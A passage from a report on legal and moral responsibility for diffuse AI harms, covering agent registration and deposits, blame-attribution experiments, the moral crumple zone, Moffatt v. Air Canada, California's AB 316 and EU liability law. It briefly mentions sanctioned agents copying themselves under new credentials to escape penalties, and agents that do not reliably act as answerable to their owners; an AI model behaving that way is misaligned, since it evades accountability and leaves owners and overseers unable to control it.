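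To be held liable, an AI agent would need something a court could take away. Leibo and colleagues suggest that agents might have to register before they can trade, and hold money or insurance against the damage they do. A court could then seize the money or cancel the registration. They also describe a version in which penalties spread to connected agents, so that those supervising a harmful agent also face closer monitoring. That version comes closer to dealing with diffuse harm because it addresses failures of supervision as well as the agent that did the damage.

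Unlike a ship, which is expensive and the only one of its kind to seize, an agent may be easy to replace. Leibo and colleagues concede that an agent under sanction could copy itself and acquire new credentials, much as a company's owners may close it to escape its debts and open another. They think institutions would have to make identities hard to replace. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related question, whether we would hold all versions of a machine responsible for what one instance did.

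If the agent has to put up a large deposit, the penalty is real, but whoever provided the deposit bears it, so the arrangement is closer to compulsory insurance than to punishing software. It could also protect owners by limiting their liability. Leibo and colleagues cite the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and which capped the owner's liability. Such a cap would benefit a company whose agents each do a little harm to many people, unless the deposit grew with the number of people affected.

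Sanctioning the system itself makes the most sense for agents without an owner. It makes less sense for Instagram's ranker and the 2018 pricing programs, whose owners a court can easily identify.

### Does calling a system an agent shift blame?

Timaite and Castelle suspect that talk of AI agency helps companies avoid blame, while Chan and colleagues deny that their use of the word shifts any responsibility. Both claims are partly about how people react to such language, which experiments can test.

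*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein et al., 2020) reports an early test of whether describing an AI as a tool or as an agent changes how people divide credit and responsibility. In 2018 the auction house Christie's had sold a portrait made with a learned model for $432,500, and the model's code drew on work by people outside the group that sold the picture. Participants judged a similar, invented case. The agent wording led them to see the AI as more like a person. It also led them to hold the artist less responsible, as critics of agent talk would expect, but to hold the technologist who had built the system more responsible, so blame didn't simply move from people to the machine.

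A second set of experiments compared algorithms with people rather than comparing two descriptions of an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues ran eight studies of hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm made the decisions than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company responsible or legally liable, apparently because they didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. This fits poorly with the view that agent talk is what protects companies, because the company benefited when people saw less of a mind in its software.

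A later study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), looked at the people who delegate the task. Nils Köbis and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so participants could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to follow. When they only set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, they could profit from false reports without asking for them, and no more than 16% were honest.

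The managers of a feed are in a similar position when they choose a metric and let a search procedure find the weights, although they may honestly not know what it will find. The result suggests that how people delegate matters more than what they call the thing they delegate to. It doesn't show whom onlookers would blame.

There is less evidence from 2026 about blame itself. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites work by Noh in which ordinary people spread responsibility across the humans and AI systems involved. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), AI agents dealt with their owners and with other people. The agents and the humans around them often treated the owner as responsible, but the agents didn't reliably behave as if they answered to the owner. When one agent's actions triggered another's, it became unclear whether the owner, the user who made the request or the organisation that deployed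 the agent was at fault.

These results don't support a general rule that calling an algorithm an agent reduces the blame people receive. The label can shift blame among people, and using an algorithm can reduce a company's share of the blame whatever the algorithm is called. The experiments with pictures and job applicants also concern fairly definite outcomes. A closer test would tell all participants about the same citywide rise in rents, describe the software as an agent to only half of them, and ask what the landlords, the vendor and the council should each do.

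### The moral crumple zone

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes the operator as taking the blame for failures that a wider arrangement of people and technology produced.

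In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. US accident investigators concluded that her inattention was the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but did not classify her as a pedestrian about to cross the car's path. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

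Vasquez did do something wrong. The objection is that she took too much of the blame, given that Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that almost never needs human intervention, a task people do badly.

For *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about crashes in cars that a person and a machine controlled together. When only one had made an error, participants mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, participants blamed the machine less. This could put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars.

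Diffuse effects also have crumple zones, people who take the blame for outcomes they had little control over. Suppose a lender employs someone to approve each refusal that its credit model recommends, and she has to get through 600 in an eight-hour day, which leaves 48 seconds for each. If the model turns out to be biased, the lender can truthfully say that a human reviewed every decision, and the reviewer may lose her job. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes an instinctive temptation to look for a human scapegoat, since people can't conventionally hold machines responsible for intentions. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the obvious scapegoats would be the on-call staff who let an earlier run continue, though others had decided how to test the models and what to monitor.

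It helps to ask what the nearest person could have changed. The reviewer could have caught a few wrong refusals, but she couldn't have slowed the queue, retrained the model or seen that it was refusing too many people under 25. Matthias's argument began with operators who lack control, but according to The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* (2023), he now thinks closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

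### What courts and legislators have done

Courts and legislators have mostly refused to let companies blame their software. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page of the airline's website said he couldn't, and Air Canada refused his claim.

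The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this a "remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is an example of a tribunal finding a company responsible without first deciding whether its software was an agent in any philosophical sense.

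California has put a similar idea into a statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was also at fault. The law therefore rules out one defence based on Matthias's argument but leaves another partly available, since he thought that nobody could foresee what a learning machine would do.

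The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

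The directive also addresses some of the difficulties that many hands and learning machines create. When judging whether a product was defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover full compensation from any one of them, which is fairly close to Floridi's idea that each contributor is fully responsible.

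A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have covered claims based on fault. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach affected what the AI system did. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it has since done so. Claims about careless use of AI in Europe therefore depend largely on each country's law.

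### Harm without a defect or a claimant

All these rules work best when one person can point to one loss. Moffatt could point to a chatbot's answer and the price he paid for a ticket. The same rules would be hard to apply to most of the effects in this report.

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a higher rent or the cost of a wrongly refused loan. Feeling slightly colder towards another political party isn't a medically recognised harm, so it isn't covered either. The defect would also be hard to identify, because a ranker that fills a feed with arguments may be working as its designers intended.

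Insomnia could count if it were severe enough, but the claimant would then have to prove what caused it. The feed in the earlier example adds 100,000 cases of insomnia to the 10 million that would have occurred anyway. Many courts ask whether the claimant would more likely than not have escaped the harm without the defendant's product. If statistics are the only evidence, the product must have at least doubled her risk. This feed raises it by only 1 percent, so all 10.1 million people with insomnia would lose if they sued.

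Neither of the recent reforms changes this. The directive's presumption helps only a claimant who can show that the causal link is likely. The withdrawn proposal would have presumed a link between the company's fault and the system's output, but the claimant would still have had to connect the output to her insomnia. California's statute bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously, but the company could instead argue that the claimant would probably have slept badly anyway.

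Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules on causation. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over a tumour that she attributed to a drug her mother took during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. This approach helps when a harm clearly comes from a certain kind of product and only the maker is unknown. A tenant could use a similar argument if pricing software had clearly raised her rent but she couldn't tell whose software it was. The approach doesn't help the user with insomnia, who can't show that any feed caused the insomnia.

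A court could go further and make the company pay for the added risk. If a case of insomnia costs someone €1,000, the feed does €100 million of damage. Divided among all 10.1 million people with insomnia, that is about €9.90 each, which hardly anyone would go to court for. A group action would make suing worthwhile, but most of the money would go to people the feed hadn't harmed. A regulator could impose a penalty of the same size more cheaply, without having to decide whose insomnia the feed had caused.

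The EU's Digital Services Act already takes roughly this approach to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the risks that their services, including their recommender systems, pose to things like public debate and people's health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company that fails to do this can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, even if no individual has proved that they were injured.

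Like Young's, these duties look forward, but they fall on the most powerful party instead of on everyone. They work fairly well for a feed, since one company runs it and can compare this year's version with last year's. They would do less about a city's rents, where each landlord or vendor could assess its own program honestly and find almost nothing wrong. Someone would need the job of assessing the city as a whole and the power to order several companies at once to change what they do.
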